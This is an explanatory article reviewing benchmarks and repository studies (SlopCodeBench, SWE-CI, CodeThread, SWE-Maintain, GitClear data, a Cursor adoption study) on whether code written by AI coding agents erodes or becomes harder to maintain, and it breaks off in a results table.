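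Verbosity is the share of lines that are wasteful or duplicated:

verbosity = lines that match a wasteful pattern or belong to a duplicate ÷ all lines

Orlanski and colleagues wrote 137 rules for the wasteful patterns, such as variables used only once and needless checks for empty lists. Verbosity is the share of lines that match a rule or are duplicates, and a line that does both counts once. If 10 of the shop's 80 lines match a rule and 8 are duplicates, with 2 lines in both groups, verbosity is (10 + 8 − 2) ÷ 80 = 0.20. The agent then adds its 24 lines to `import_orders`. Ten of them are a block pasted from elsewhere in the program, and three others match a rule. Both copies of the block count, so the total rises by 10 + 10 + 3 = 23 to 39, and verbosity becomes 39 ÷ 104 = 0.375.

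An early announcement of the benchmark, *slop code bench*, presents these as "two surface properties", not as a definition of code quality as a whole. It is sensible to read the results with that limit in mind.

### Solve rates and the decline

The first version tested 11 models: four Claude models up to Opus 4.6, six OpenAI models up to GPT 5.4, and GLM 4.7. Each model ran in its own company's harness if one existed, with a bare prompt and up to two hours per checkpoint. A checkpoint counts as strictly solved only if the program passes every test for that checkpoint and all earlier ones.

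| | First version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Problems and checkpoints | 20 and 93 | 36 and 196 |
| Models | 11 | 15 |
| Best strict solve rate | 17.2% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 14.8% (GPT 5.5) |
| Best rate on core tests only | 53.8% | 67.3% |
| Runs in which erosion rose | 80% | 77% |
| Runs in which verbosity rose | 89.8% | 75.5% |
| Human repositories compared | 48 | 473 |

No agent in the first version solved every checkpoint of any problem, and the strict rate had fallen to 0.5 percent by the last checkpoint. These results overstate the problem, because one forgotten edge case at the second checkpoint makes every later checkpoint fail too, however good the new code is. Without the old tests, the best rate in the first version was 23.7 percent, from GPT 5.3 Codex. Most of the decline came from tests of error handling, where the agent often has to guess at cases the specification doesn't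 spell out. The strict rate therefore mainly measures thoroughness rather than design.

Erosion and verbosity relate more directly to what people complain about in agents' code. In a problem about simulating logic circuits, Claude Opus 4.6 kept adding to `main()`, the function that starts the program. Over eight checkpoints, the function grew from 84 lines to 1,099, and its cyclomatic complexity rose from 29 to 285. By the end it had nine branches, one per command, and each repeated much the same code for reading the command's options. A programmer would usually have moved that code into a helper after the second or third command.

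Not every run declined. In the later version, between a fifth and a quarter of runs finished without a rise in one measure or the other. The models that lead FrontierCode 2.0 came out too late to be included in either version, so it's unclear how far they share the problem.

### Is the comparison with human code fair?

In the first version, agents' code had an average erosion of 0.68 and verbosity of 0.33, compared with 0.31 and 0.15 for the 48 human-maintained Python repositories. The repositories included large projects such as Django and scikit-learn, and eight small ones with under 1,000 GitHub stars. Orlanski and colleagues describe this as a reference point, not a matched comparison, because the repositories differ from the agents' programs in task, age and process.

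Those differences matter a good deal. Django and scikit-learn have had years of review and cleanup, while the agents' programs are at most eight checkpoints old. Airflow, another of the repositories, has more than a million lines, so one huge function barely affects its erosion score. In a small command-line tool, the same function could hold most of the complexity. The small human projects are more relevant, and their scores vary widely. One bot of about 1,600 lines, scdlbot, scored 0.93 on erosion and 0.42 on verbosity, worse than the average agent on both, while two other projects of similar or smaller size had no erosion. The 473 repositories in the later version also include small hobby projects, which partly answers the objection about size, but their developers were still not working from the specifications the agents were given.

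Another problem with the verbosity measure is that its 137 rules may miss the kinds of waste that people produce, because Orlanski and colleagues wrote them to catch waste they had seen in agents' code. These rules account for nearly all of the gap in verbosity between agents' code and human code, flagging 32 percent of agents' lines and 11 percent of human ones. Duplicated lines make up 8 percent of agents' code and 6 percent of human code, a much smaller difference than complaints about copy-paste would suggest. But duplication accounted for most of the growth in verbosity as agents extended their programs.

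The comparison over time avoids some of this, because it measures each program against its own past. Orlanski and colleagues took up to 30 snapshots from the history of each of 20 human repositories. Their abstract describes human code as staying flat, but in their detailed results it also declined, though less often and by less than agents' code. Two thirds of the repositories ended more verbose than they began, and erosion rose in 55 percent of them, compared with 79 percent of agents' runs. Median growth in verbosity was 25 percent for human code and 43 percent for agents' code. The intervals in this comparison still differ, because a human snapshot may follow a week of small fixes, whereas every checkpoint in an agent's run adds a substantial feature.

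The benchmark lacks a comparison group of human programmers who receive the same specifications one at a time, without knowing what comes next. They should also get the same instructions as the agents. The standard prompt asked for a program that meets the specification and added, "That is all you need to do." Many people would write a sprawling `main()` if given those instructions.

### Asking for clean code

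Orlanski and colleagues also tested two other prompts that asked for better code, rerunning the first version's 20 problems with GPT 5.3 Codex and GPT 5.4. One prompt banned needless error handling, trivial wrappers, long chains of `if` and `else`, and functions that do everything. The other told the agent to plan first, write a simple solution and then refactor it.

The prompt with the bans cut verbosity at the first checkpoint by about a third for both models. With GPT 5.4, it also lowered average erosion on all 20 problems. Quality then declined at about the same rate as without it. Code that starts cleaner and declines at the same rate also ends cleaner, so the instruction helped even though it did not stop the decline. Orlanski and colleagues left open whether tools that enforce good structure at every checkpoint could slow the decline.

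Across 20 problems and two models, the cleaner code did not consistently pass more tests in any group. It was not cheaper to extend either. GPT 5.4's whole run cost $450 with the bans and $304 without them, perhaps partly because tidying takes work. On one problem, the cost nearly tripled while the pass rate fell from 37 to 27 percent.

This result fits poorly with the idea behind the benchmark, that eroded code is hard to extend. If it is, code with less erosion should make later checkpoints easier. Orlanski and colleagues also found almost no correlation between erosion at one checkpoint and success at the next (−0.003 in the first version and −0.018 in the later one). Erosion predicted the cost of the next checkpoint only weakly, with correlations of 0.127 and 0.167. The number of lines of code predicted both success and cost better, but programs also get longer as the requirements get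 harder, so length may only reflect difficulty.

The benchmark gives good evidence that erosion and verbosity scores get worse as agents extend their programs, but very little evidence that a higher score makes the next change fail. Perhaps current agents can handle tangled code for a handful of checkpoints but would struggle after fifty. The two scores may also capture what annoys a human reader and miss what causes an agent to make mistakes.

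### Later test results as the measure

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that code is maintainable if later changes to it succeed, so it's enough to keep changing the code and count the tests that pass, without deciding which metric to trust. Each of its 100 tasks uses two points in the history of a real Python project, on average 233 days and 71 commits (recorded changes) apart. The agents start from the earlier code and try to pass the later code's tests.

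Two agents work on each task for up to 20 rounds. In each round, an architect agent reads the failing tests and the source code, then writes at most five requirements in ordinary language. A programmer agent implements them, and the tests run again. The same model fills both roles.

After each round, a score called normalized change measures how the number of passing tests has changed since the start. If the number has risen or stayed the same, the score is the number of tests gained divided by the number the project's developers gained. If it has fallen, the score is minus the number lost divided by the starting number. Suppose 40 tests pass at the start and 50 pass on the developers' later code. An agent whose code passes 45 tests after the first round, 48 after the second and 36 after the third scores 0.5, 0.8 and −0.1.

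EvoScore is a weighted average of these scores, in which round *i* has weight γ^*i*. With γ = 1, all rounds count equally, and the example's EvoScore is 0.4. With γ = 2, the weights are 2, 4 and 8, and the EvoScore drops to 0.24 because the bad last round counts most.

Chen and colleagues tested 20 models from eight companies. Within each company, newer models scored higher, and the Claude Opus models led throughout. Most models avoided breaking previously passing tests on fewer than a quarter of the tasks, and only two, both Claude Opus models, did so on more than half. On the problems they solved, all 20 models generally wrote code that scored worse than the developers' on the Maintainability Index, an older formula that combines Halstead volume, cyclomatic complexity and length. However, 15 of the models beat the developers on Pylint, which checks matters such as naming and line length.

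Frequent breakage is a real problem for anyone who maintains a project, whatever causes it. But EvoScore does not isolate maintainability. A model that is better at programming passes more tests in every round, and gets a higher score even if its code is no easier to change. Since one model plays both parts, a low score can also come from badly written requirements. And the requirements left for late rounds tend to be the hard ones. Chen and colleagues suggest this themselves as the reason why breakages became more frequent in later rounds for 12 of the 20 models. (Twenty coin tosses would produce 12 or more heads about a quarter of the time, so there may be little to explain.)

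The ranking also changes with γ. Kimi, GLM and Qwen models move up when late rounds count more, while GPT, DeepSeek and MiniMax models move down. The paper interprets this as a sign that the companies value maintainability differently, but a model would also move up if it started slowly and then caught up.

SWE-CI has the advantage of using real projects, but people have already settled their main design, so it is a weak test of an agent's ability to choose one. SlopCodeBench leaves that choice to the agent and measures structure separately from test results, but its programs are small and its later checkpoints may be harder for reasons unrelated to the earlier code. *SWE-Milestone* (2026), which Orlanski and colleagues cite as EvoClaw, comes closer to a controlled comparison. They report that agents passed 80 percent of its milestones in isolation and 38 percent when they had to continue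 from their own earlier work. But that drop combines the effects of the agent's old bugs and its old design.

An experimenter can tell them apart only by giving the same agent the same new requirement on two working versions of the same program. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* does this with human and agent code in its benchmark, CodeThread.

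## Testing whether agent-written code makes the next change harder

CodeThread compares two versions of a project, one with the original human code and one in which a coding agent has rewritten part of it. It starts from an ordinary benchmark task, such as a bug report with tests for the fix. The researchers delete the working code inside the functions that the task concerns, leaving only their names and parameters. A language model that can see the original code describes what that code did, and a coding agent fills in the functions again from the description. The agent then attempts the original task on each version separately, and the same tests score both attempts.

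In the delivery-fee example, the test would start with the shop's `shipping_fee` function from before the kilogram surcharge existed. An agent would rewrite that flat-fee function from a description. It would then add the surcharge to the human version and, in a separate run, to the rewritten one.

The rewritten code has to pass all the pass-to-pass tests, which shows that it restored the old behaviour, at least where the tests cover it. It also has to fail all the fail-to-pass tests, because otherwise there would be nothing left to fix.

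### A loss of about five points

*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* applies this design to 1,377 tasks from four benchmarks, covering 78 repositories and ten programming languages. The researchers ran four models released before mid-2026, once per task and version. The table shows how many points each model's resolve rate changed when it started from agent code instead of human code, on the 406 tasks that passed the filter for all four models. (The published percentages imply the task counts for the first three benchmarks.)

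| Benchmark | Shared tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 99 | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 32 | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 259 | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | 16 | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

GLM 4.7 has the largest drop, from 45.2 to 32.0 percent on SWE-bench Pro. The rows for FeatBench and SWE-bench Multilingual provide almost no information. FeatBench, a set of feature requests, has only 16 shared tasks, so Claude's gain of 6.2 points comes from one task and GPT-5's loss of 12.5 points comes from two. Every difference on SWE-bench Multilingual comes from a single task.

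The total is more reliable than any one cell. Across all tasks left for each model after the filter, agents resolved 1,362 issues starting from human code and 1,231 starting from agent code, a loss of about 5 points over some 2,500 pairs of runs. The average drop on the shared tasks was larger for refactoring (8.2 points) than for bug fixes (4.1 points).

In 454 of these pairs, the agent succeeded from one version and failed from the other. It succeeded from the human version in 292 of them (64.3 percent) and from the other version in 162. Chance alone would very rarely produce such an uneven split. But the 162 cases suggest how much results vary when an agent tries the same issue twice. With only one run per version, nobody can tell which individual failures the inherited code caused.

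### What predicted the failures

The researchers then looked for properties of the code that separated the 292 cases from the 162. They fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how much each property shifts the odds of one outcome over the other when the rest are held constant. The regression included twelve properties and used the 405 split cases with complete data. Eight of the properties were differences in static metrics: cyclomatic complexity, cognitive complexity, Halstead volume and logical lines, each measured after the first change and again after the second.

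None of the four metrics, measured on the inherited code, helped predict which version would succeed when the other failed. Their odds ratios were all between 0.92 and 1.03, where 1 means no effect. When the agent's rewritten code was longer or more tangled than the human code, the human version was no more likely to be the only one that succeeded.

The human version was more likely to win a split case when the agent had changed how the code handles bad input or errors, with an odds ratio of 1.83. If the human version would otherwise win 60 percent of split cases (odds of 1.5 to 1), it would win about 73 percent of those with such a change (odds of 2.75 to 1). The true ratio could plausibly lie between 1.15 and 2.92. A language model labelled which rewrites had changed this behaviour. A second model's labels gave a similar ratio of 1.70, and human checkers confirmed 48 of 50 labels, though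 they could see the model's answer while judging.

One of the published cases comes from a C program that manages a cluster of database servers. The function moves a slot, a portion of the data, from one server to another. This Python sketch simplifies the two versions, with invented names and an invented error message:

```python
# Human version
def move_slot(slot, source, target):
    error = transfer(slot, source, target)
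    if error:
        return 0
    set_owner(slot, target)
    return 1

# Agent version
def move_slot(slot, source, target):
    error = transfer(slot, source, target)
    if error:
        if "unknown slot" not in error:
            return 0
        print(error)
    set_owner(slot, target)
    return 1
```

The human version returns 0 after any failure, so the caller can detect that the move did not happen. The agent's version prints certain errors and continues as if the move had worked, yet it passed the existing tests. When the agent later worked on the follow-on issue, it did not change these lines, and they made that issue's test fail. This is the same kind of fault as the shop's default fee of 5 euros for an unknown country, and it would barely show up in a count of branches or lines.

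Two other properties were statistically significant. The human version was more likely to win when the agent's second change was longer on its own code than on the human code, but the extra length may be a symptom of difficulty, since a struggling agent often writes more. The human version also won more often on tasks that were easy for the other models.

All twelve properties together explain little. McFadden's R² was 0.069, on a scale from 0 for a model that adds nothing to 1 for perfect prediction. The researchers also had a language model examine 262 cases in which only the human version succeeded and the agent's rewrite differed from the original in more than style. It traced the failing test to that difference in 54 of them, about a fifth. If luck produced most of the 162 wins for agent code, it should have produced a similar number for human code. That would leave roughly 130 failures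 to explain, and 54 is a larger share of those.

The result on static metrics doesn't show that bloat is harmless. CodeThread specifies which functions the agent should fill in, fixes their parameters and describes the steps of the original code, so the agent has little opportunity to add a needless class or build the whole program around the wrong idea. The experiment compares two ways of writing a few functions and leaves out most of the design decisions Karpathy complained about.

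### Agents on their own history

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents more freedom in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* Their benchmark, SWE-Maintain, contains 100 sequences of three real changes, taken from the histories of 50 Python projects. The agent gets a short request, typically 24 words, but never sees the tests, and it decides where and how to make the change. It does the second and third tasks twice, starting once from the developers' code for the earlier tasks and once from its own. Each task begins in a new session, so the agent has the files but no memory of the earlier work.

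Pan and colleagues first applied the developers' changes in order and confirmed that the tests from earlier tasks still passed, except a few that later changes had deliberately made obsolete. They then tested five coding systems, including Claude Code and OpenHands, with two models newer than CodeThread's, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. This produced 1,996 pairs of runs.

Agents completed the new task 5.6 points less often when they started from their own code (95 percent interval, 4.1 to 7.2). The loss appeared in all ten combinations of system and model. On the first task, where both runs started from identical code, the difference was 1.8 points in the opposite direction, so chance variation between runs is an unlikely explanation. The loss grew from 4.0 points on the second task to 7.2 on the third.

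When success also requires the tests from earlier tasks to pass, the loss rises to 14.0 points. Much of that increase is built into the measure. An agent that failed the first task begins the second with failing tests that it can't see and that nobody has asked it to repair. Pan and colleagues therefore separated the pairs by whether the agent's own starting code passed the earlier tests:

| Agent's starting code | Pairs | All tests pass, from developers' code | All tests pass, from own code | Difference (95% interval) | Difference on the new task alone (95% interval) |
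|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −14.0 (−16.1 to −11.9) | −5.6 (−7.2 to −4.1) |
| Fails earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −21.9 (−24.5 to −19.3) | −7.6 (−9.7 to −5.6) |
| Passes earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | +2.3 (−0.9 to +5.5) | −1.4 (−4.0 to +1.1) |
| Passes them, and has not already solved the new task | 619 | 54.3% | 57.0% | +2.7 (−0.5 to +6.1) | −1.1 (−3.8 to +1.6) |

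About two thirds of the agents' starting points already failed an earlier test. In 28 percent of those, the agent had produced no usable change on the preceding task. In another 26 percent, the tests used names or parameters that the agent's code lacked. Some of these failures may be unfair, because a developer's test can call a function by a name that a 24-word request never mentioned. Even when the code ran but gave wrong results, agents completed the new task 4.4 percentage points less often than when they started from the developers' code.

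In one case, an agent's earlier mistake led it to fail the next task. The project python_unidiff reads patch files, and the first request was for a helper that reads a patch from a string. The developer wrapped the string so that the program could read it like a file. The agent instead split the string into lines, which removed the line endings, and its code failed the tests. The next request was to let the main constructor accept strings too. When the agent started from the developer's code, it wrapped the string and passed. When it started from its own code, it read the earlier line-splitting code, copied that approach into the constructor and failed again.

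The loss disappears in the bottom row, which covers cases where the inherited code passes the earlier tests and the new task is still unsolved. There, agents score 2.7 points higher when they start from their own code (interval −0.5 to +6.1). Pan and colleagues conclude that the debt agents leave to other agents is mainly broken behaviour, and report no sign that the code is harder to build on. Their interval rules out a loss of more than half a point on the combined measure, but a loss of up to 3.8 points on the new task alone remains possible.

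### Why CodeThread still finds a cost

CodeThread includes only agent code that passes the existing tests, but still finds a loss of about 5 points. This seems at first to contradict the bottom row of SWE-Maintain.

Untested behaviour could account for part of the conflict. In SWE-Maintain, the earlier tests check the behaviour that the agent had just been asked to produce. In CodeThread, the pass-to-pass tests are the ones the project already had, and some may barely exercise the functions that the agent rewrote. This is why the database function passed despite its changed error handling. If this explanation is right, the two studies largely agree that inherited mistakes hurt the next agent, but differ in how many mistakes the tests filtered out beforehand.

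SWE-Maintain also contains code that passed its tests but caused failures later. In parse_crontab, a library that reads schedules, the first task was to make the code run on Python 3, which no longer has the function `xrange`. The developer defined `xrange` once for the whole file. The agent replaced it only in the places the task exercised, and its code passed the tests for two tasks in a row. Later code from the project's history used `xrange` again, and 8 of 10 tests failed on the agent's version because the name wasn't defined. This result overstates the harm, because people wrote the later code for the developer's version, and anyone adding it to the agent's version would have seen the error on the first run.

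The bottom row also contains easier tasks. Starting from the developers' code, agents passed all the tests on 54 percent of them, compared with 24 percent of the tasks where the agents' own code had failed earlier tests. Awkward starting code might do less harm when the task is easy, though CodeThread's regression gives some reason to doubt this, since human code had its clearest advantage on the tasks that other models found easy.

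CodeThread's filter may exaggerate how much harder agent-written code makes the next change. Many of its tasks are bug fixes, so the original human function contains a bug. If an agent rewrites the function without the bug, its code passes the fail-to-pass tests, and the filter throws that case out. The filter therefore removes some of the agents' best work along with the code that broke something. It kept 754 of 1,377 tasks for MiniMax M2.5 and 704 for GLM 4.7, though the researchers say it keeps a large majority.

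The models may also remember the human code. Pan and colleagues raise this possibility for their own benchmark but discount it, because an advantage from memory should also have shown up in the bottom row. Memory is a more serious concern for CodeThread, which uses some of the best-known open-source projects. An agent that partly remembers the published fix for a Django bug can apply it almost word for word to the human code, but has to adapt it to a rewritten version.

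Finally, SWE-Maintain is small. Half of its repositories have fewer than about 1,750 lines of Python, the typical developer change touches 17 lines, and each sequence ends after three tasks. An agent can read most of such a project before editing anything, so poor structure is unlikely to hinder it. More than a quarter of the later tasks don't depend on the earlier ones at all. Pan and colleagues advise teams to protect later maintenance by keeping old tests passing, not by reviewing agents' code for structure. The evidence supports keeping old tests passing, but the advice against structural review would need a test on a large codebase that agents have extended for months, and neither benchmark comes close to that.

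### Will messy code stop mattering?

If agents maintain the code, it may not matter that people find it ugly. Readable names and small functions help human readers, who have limited memory and patience, but an agent may not need them.

*Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (Trivedi and Schmitt, 2026) tests this with six pairs of repositories. The repositories in each pair behave the same, but one breaks far fewer of the rules in SonarQube, a static analysis tool. For three pairs, an agent made a clean codebase messier by duplicating logic, merging helper functions into their callers and adding dead code. For the other three, an agent cleaned up a messy codebase. The project's tests had to keep passing throughout. Both researchers work for SonarSource, which makes SonarQube and has an interest in showing that clean code is worthwhile.

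The researchers wrote 33 tasks that describe only what the finished program should do. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted each task ten times on a cleaner version of the code and ten times on a messier one, for 660 trials in all. It passed 91.3 percent of the hidden tests on the cleaner code and 92.1 percent on the messier code, which is effectively the same. On the cleaner code, it used 7.1 percent fewer input tokens and 8.5 percent fewer output tokens, and it went back to files it had already edited 34 percent less often.

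The token savings were uneven. Excluding six control tasks, the agent used fewer input tokens on the cleaner code in 16 tasks and more in 11, with differences from −47 to +44 percent. On the control tasks, which involved code identical in both versions, it used 3.8 percent more on the "cleaner" side, so an average saving of 7 percent isn't far above the noise. The clearest saving, 10.7 percent, came on tasks that spanned several modules. There was no saving on tasks that centred on one very complex function or class.

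Two tasks help explain the difference. In a library for Java bytecode, the cleanup replaced two very long functions with short ones that call named helpers. The agent could search for the right helper, and used 35 percent fewer input tokens. In a job-scheduling service, the cleanup left the central logic alone and added helpers around it, and the agent used 8 percent more input tokens. Extra structure helped when the agent could use it to find the relevant code, but otherwise gave the agent more to read.

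This is good evidence that an agent can complete single tasks in moderately messy code at slightly higher cost. It is consistent with SlopCodeBench, where less eroded code did not make later checkpoints easier to pass. But Trivedi and Schmitt designed their messy versions to behave exactly like the clean ones, so the experiment excludes the inherited faults that hurt agents in SWE-Maintain and CodeThread. An agent that writes messy code in ordinary use may also introduce such faults.

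Much worse code may also take many more tokens to change. In *The Economic Benefit of Refactoring* (2026), the programmer Edwards-Alexander describes an application of about 150,000 lines, written entirely by agents, in which one Rust file had grown to 17,000 lines. After he had it refactored, the same change took 83 percent fewer input tokens than before. This was one informal trial on an extreme file, though one would expect a file to grow that large if agents keep adding to it and nobody reads the result.

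Agents may be least dependable at cleaning up the code that most needs it, which weakens the case for letting them write messy code now and fix it later. *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (2026) measured how often AI refactoring broke working code at different levels of CodeHealth, a maintainability score from 1 to 10. Medium-sized models broke healthy code significantly less often than unhealthy code. Claude Code showed no significant difference, but it made cautious edits, and the data contained little code that scored below 7. *From Cosmetic to Structural* (2026) included worse code and compared agents guided by a maintainability metric with agents given only a basic prompt. For code that scored 9, the guidance raised the share of effective refactorings by 26 to 34 percentage points. For code that scored 5, it made almost no difference in C++ and lowered the share by 8 points in Java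 and 25 in Python, because the more ambitious edits broke behaviour more often. The estimates for bad code rest on few cases.

### Throwing the code away

Another possibility is to stop maintaining the code. *Disposable Implementations* (Treude, 2026) examines the idea that agents could write a new implementation whenever the requirements change, working from the specification, the tests and records of past decisions. Treude calls this regeneration. If it worked, most technical debt would disappear with the old code. Treude quotes the programmer Chad Fowler, who considers it irrational to always preserve code once it is easy to generate.

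Treude's main worry is that old code contains knowledge nobody wrote down. Suppose a payment service retries failed transactions in a particular way because of an outage years ago. If no document or test covers this, a regenerated service can pass every check and cause the same outage again.

CodeThread offers some evidence on this point, although its designers had another purpose. Its first step is a small-scale regeneration in which an agent rebuilds a few functions from a written description and has to pass the existing tests. In 2,153 of 2,517 cases, the rebuilt code differed from the original in more than style. Some differences were harmless, such as a different algorithm with the same output. Others were changes like the one in the database function, and they occurred even though a model that could see the original code had written the description.

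Few successes have been published. Treude reports that Bartz-Beielstein deleted a 239-line module from a forecasting library and had Claude Opus 5.5 rebuild it three times. All three versions passed the 37 checks, but the records and checks that made this possible came to 805 lines, more than three times the length of the module. Timson describes a team whose agents replaced 86 services, about half a million lines of code, with a single new program. The old code, including its bugs, served as the specification, and the team had to discard the first set of generated tests because they checked nothing. This single migration can't show whether a team could do the same thing every month.

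In both examples, the effort went into describing and checking behaviour. A specification precise enough to regenerate a program safely starts to resemble code, and somebody has to maintain it. For a small internal tool that few people depend on, losing an occasional detail may be acceptable. For a system whose failure is expensive, generating the replacement is the easy part, and agents do much less to reduce the work of verifying it and moving existing data across.

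### People who inherit agents' code

The claim that agents will do the maintenance is still a prediction. In *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026), people did about 83 percent of the maintenance on AI-generated files. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), they made almost nine in ten of the later commits that modified agents' code. But CodeThread, SWE-Maintain and the cleanliness experiment all used agents to make the later change, so none of them measured how well a person copes with code that an agent wrote.

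People may find code hard to change for reasons that don't trouble an agent. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) describes "comprehension debt", which builds up when a team accepts code that none of its members can yet explain or safely change. One developer said that agents write extremely long functions and avoid restructuring them, even when the structure is their own. Some teams had stopped diagnosing bugs in such code and handed them back to the agent, relying on regression tests to check the repair. Those teams risk missing the kind of fault that CodeThread found, where the code's behaviour changes but the tests still pass.

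The closest experiment with people predates coding agents. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports a late-2024 experiment in which developers added a feature to a Java web application, some with AI assistants such as GitHub Copilot and some without. Other developers were then randomly assigned to extend that code without AI help. The 75 who submitted valid solutions took a median of 136 minutes on the AI-assisted code and 173 minutes on the code written without AI. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.56), and the interval ran from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower on the AI-assisted code, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction. Two thirds of the developers assigned to the second phase never submitted a valid solution, and those who gave up may have had the worst code to work with.

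Borg and colleagues saw no developer hand the whole first task to an autonomous agent. Developers steered most of the assisted code line by line or function by function, so it was very different from an application that nobody has read. CodeThread could supply the missing comparison if developers, instead of an agent, fixed the same issue in the human and agent versions. Its researchers left this out because it would have required recruiting many developers, and because a developer's familiarity with a project would be hard to control for.

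## Reading the evidence from real repositories

Real repositories have the large codebases, many developers and years of changes that the experiments leave out. But nobody assigned agents to those projects at random. A project that uses agents heavily may also be younger, have a different kind of team, or be building a different kind of software, and any of these can affect the quality of its code.

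### Finding out who wrote the code

Git, the system that stores a repository's history, records who committed a change but not whether an agent wrote it. Some tools sign their commits, but this practice can change over time. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, signed almost no commits before February 2026 and then about a million a month through the spring, according to Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026). Anyone counting signatures would have seen a sharp rise in Cursor code, even if developers were using the editor as before.

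Asking developers gives different numbers again. In *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size*, the analytics firm DX put the AI-authored share of code at 27.4 percent for the first quarter of 2026. DX's figure for the second quarter was 51.9 percent, but flamehaven (2026) points out in *AI-Assisted Coding* that this came from developers' own estimates of how much coding they delegate to AI. GitClear, another analytics firm, looked at repositories and found AI assistance in about a quarter of commits.

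Missing labels also distort comparisons between agent and human code. Suppose agents' code has 30 warnings per 1,000 lines and human code has 20. If agents wrote 40 percent of the unlabelled code, that code averages 24 warnings, and a study that treats it all as human finds a gap of 6 instead of 10. Missing labels can also make the gap look too large. Commits signed by an agent probably come more often from agents working alone, so they may look worse than agent code that a developer tidied up and committed under their own name.

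Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) study commits from thousands of GitHub repositories, using only those whose Git metadata names an AI tool so they don't have to guess which involved AI. They run static analysis on the code just before and just after each commit, which ties each new warning to the commit that introduced it. They wanted to find out whether the resulting technical debt persists, gets refactored or accumulates.

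A warning can stay in the code for a year because fixing it would take a lot of work, or because it is harmless and nobody cares, so its persistence alone doesn't show how serious it is. Developers also leave plenty of their own warnings in place, so the survival rate of warnings in agents' code is hard to interpret without the rate for human code in similar projects.

### GitClear's 623 million changes

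The most widely quoted figures on code quality in the AI era come from GitClear, which sells code analytics. ITWeb dates its latest analysis to June 2026. It covers 623 million code changes from 2023 to mid-2026. LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026) and flamehaven describe the main measures:

| Measure | What it counts | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Moved code, a proxy for refactoring | Share of changed lines that someone relocated or restructured instead of writing or deleting them | −70% |
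| Duplicated blocks | Runs of five or more meaningful lines that repeat | +81% |
| Error masking | Density of constructs that suppress signs of unexpected input | +47% |
| Legacy refactoring | Changes that remove or update code nobody has touched for over 12 months | −74% |
| Functional connectivity | How often new code calls other functions | −35% |

The pattern matches programmers' complaints. In the delivery-fee example, the agent-style version has its own weight check instead of calling `check_weight`, which lowers functional connectivity. Its default fee of 5 euros is a clear case of error masking.

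But each measure is a proxy. Error masking includes catch blocks, stubbed methods and safe-navigation operators, which return an empty value instead of raising an error when an object is missing. Programmers often use these deliberately, and a count doesn't distinguish careful uses from careless ones.

The fall in moved code is also hard to interpret because moved code is measured as a share of all changed lines. If a team changes 500 lines a week and 100 of them are moved, the share is 20 percent. If agents help the team change 2,500 lines a week and it still moves 100, the share drops to 4 percent, although the team is refactoring as much as before. It is fair to argue that a bigger codebase needs more refactoring, but that is a different claim from saying that developers have stopped refactoring.

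Changes in what people build can produce similar effects. A repository created this spring has no code older than a year, so a boom in new projects would lower the average rate of legacy refactoring even if every established team maintained its old code as well as before. People who could not program before can now start projects too, and their habits affect the same averages.

The timing also suggests that coding agents are only part of the explanation. According to flamehaven, moved code fell from 21 percent of changed lines in 2022 to under 4 percent in 2026. If the 70 percent drop is measured from 2023, as the duplication figure is, the share had already fallen to about 13 percent or less that year. Roughly half of the fall since 2022 would then have happened by 2023, before coding agents were in common use. Earlier AI tools, such as autocomplete and chatbots, may have contributed to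 that half, but so may other changes in those years.

GitClear sells its measures, so it has a commercial reason to find that they matter. Its chief executive, Bill Harding, attributes the figures to AI, which he told LeadDev "strongly prefers to write code that won't be labeled as a defect". This is plausible, and it is close to Karpathy's complaint about over-defensive code. But the data show a trend during a period when AI use rose, and they don't separate the effect of AI from that of other changes. Harding does acknowledge that duplication has recently grown more slowly.

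GitClear has been more careful about causes when the results favoured AI. Its *Canonical List of Data-Backed AI Developer Productivity and Code Quality Research* summarises the company's January 2026 study, in which heavy AI users produced 4 to 10 times as much durable code as non-users and 9 times as much churn. GitClear says the jump in productivity reflects who uses AI most. If the most productive developers are also the keenest users, the higher churn may also reflect who uses AI rather than the effect of using it.

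Data from another vendor, DX, suggest the opposite about maintainability. *The State of AI Impact in Engineering* (2026) reports that DX's maintainability score rose 3.8 percent between the first and second quarters of 2026, while developers' confidence that a change won't break anything fell 6.1 percent. The maintainability score reflects how easily developers can understand their codebase. An AI assistant that explains tangled code would raise the score even if the code itself didn't improve, so DX and GitClear could both be right.

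### What happened when projects adopted Cursor

A stronger design compares projects before and after they start using an agent, and also with similar projects that don't use one. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) does this for 806 open-source repositories that adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025. It dates each adoption by the first commit of a Cursor configuration file, which contains instructions for the agent in that project.

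To find comparable projects, He and colleagues estimated how likely each repository was to adopt Cursor in a given month. They based the estimate on the repository's age and its activity in each of the previous six months, including stars, issues, PRs and active users. The monthly figures help distinguish a growing project from a fading one that had the same number of PRs last month. For each adopter, they picked the three non-adopters in the same main language with the closest estimates. Many adopters shared a match, so the comparison group had 1,380 repositories, fewer than three per adopter.

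They then used a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose a project's complexity rises by 60 percent after it adopts Cursor, while complexity in similar projects rises by 15 percent over the same months. The method attributes only the excess to Cursor, an increase of about 39 percent (1.60 ÷ 1.15 ≈ 1.39). The actual study used a statistical model to predict each adopter's results without Cursor, and the effect is the gap between the predicted and actual results.

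| Outcome | Average change after adoption (standard error) |
|---|---|
| Commits per month | +2.6% (4.4) |
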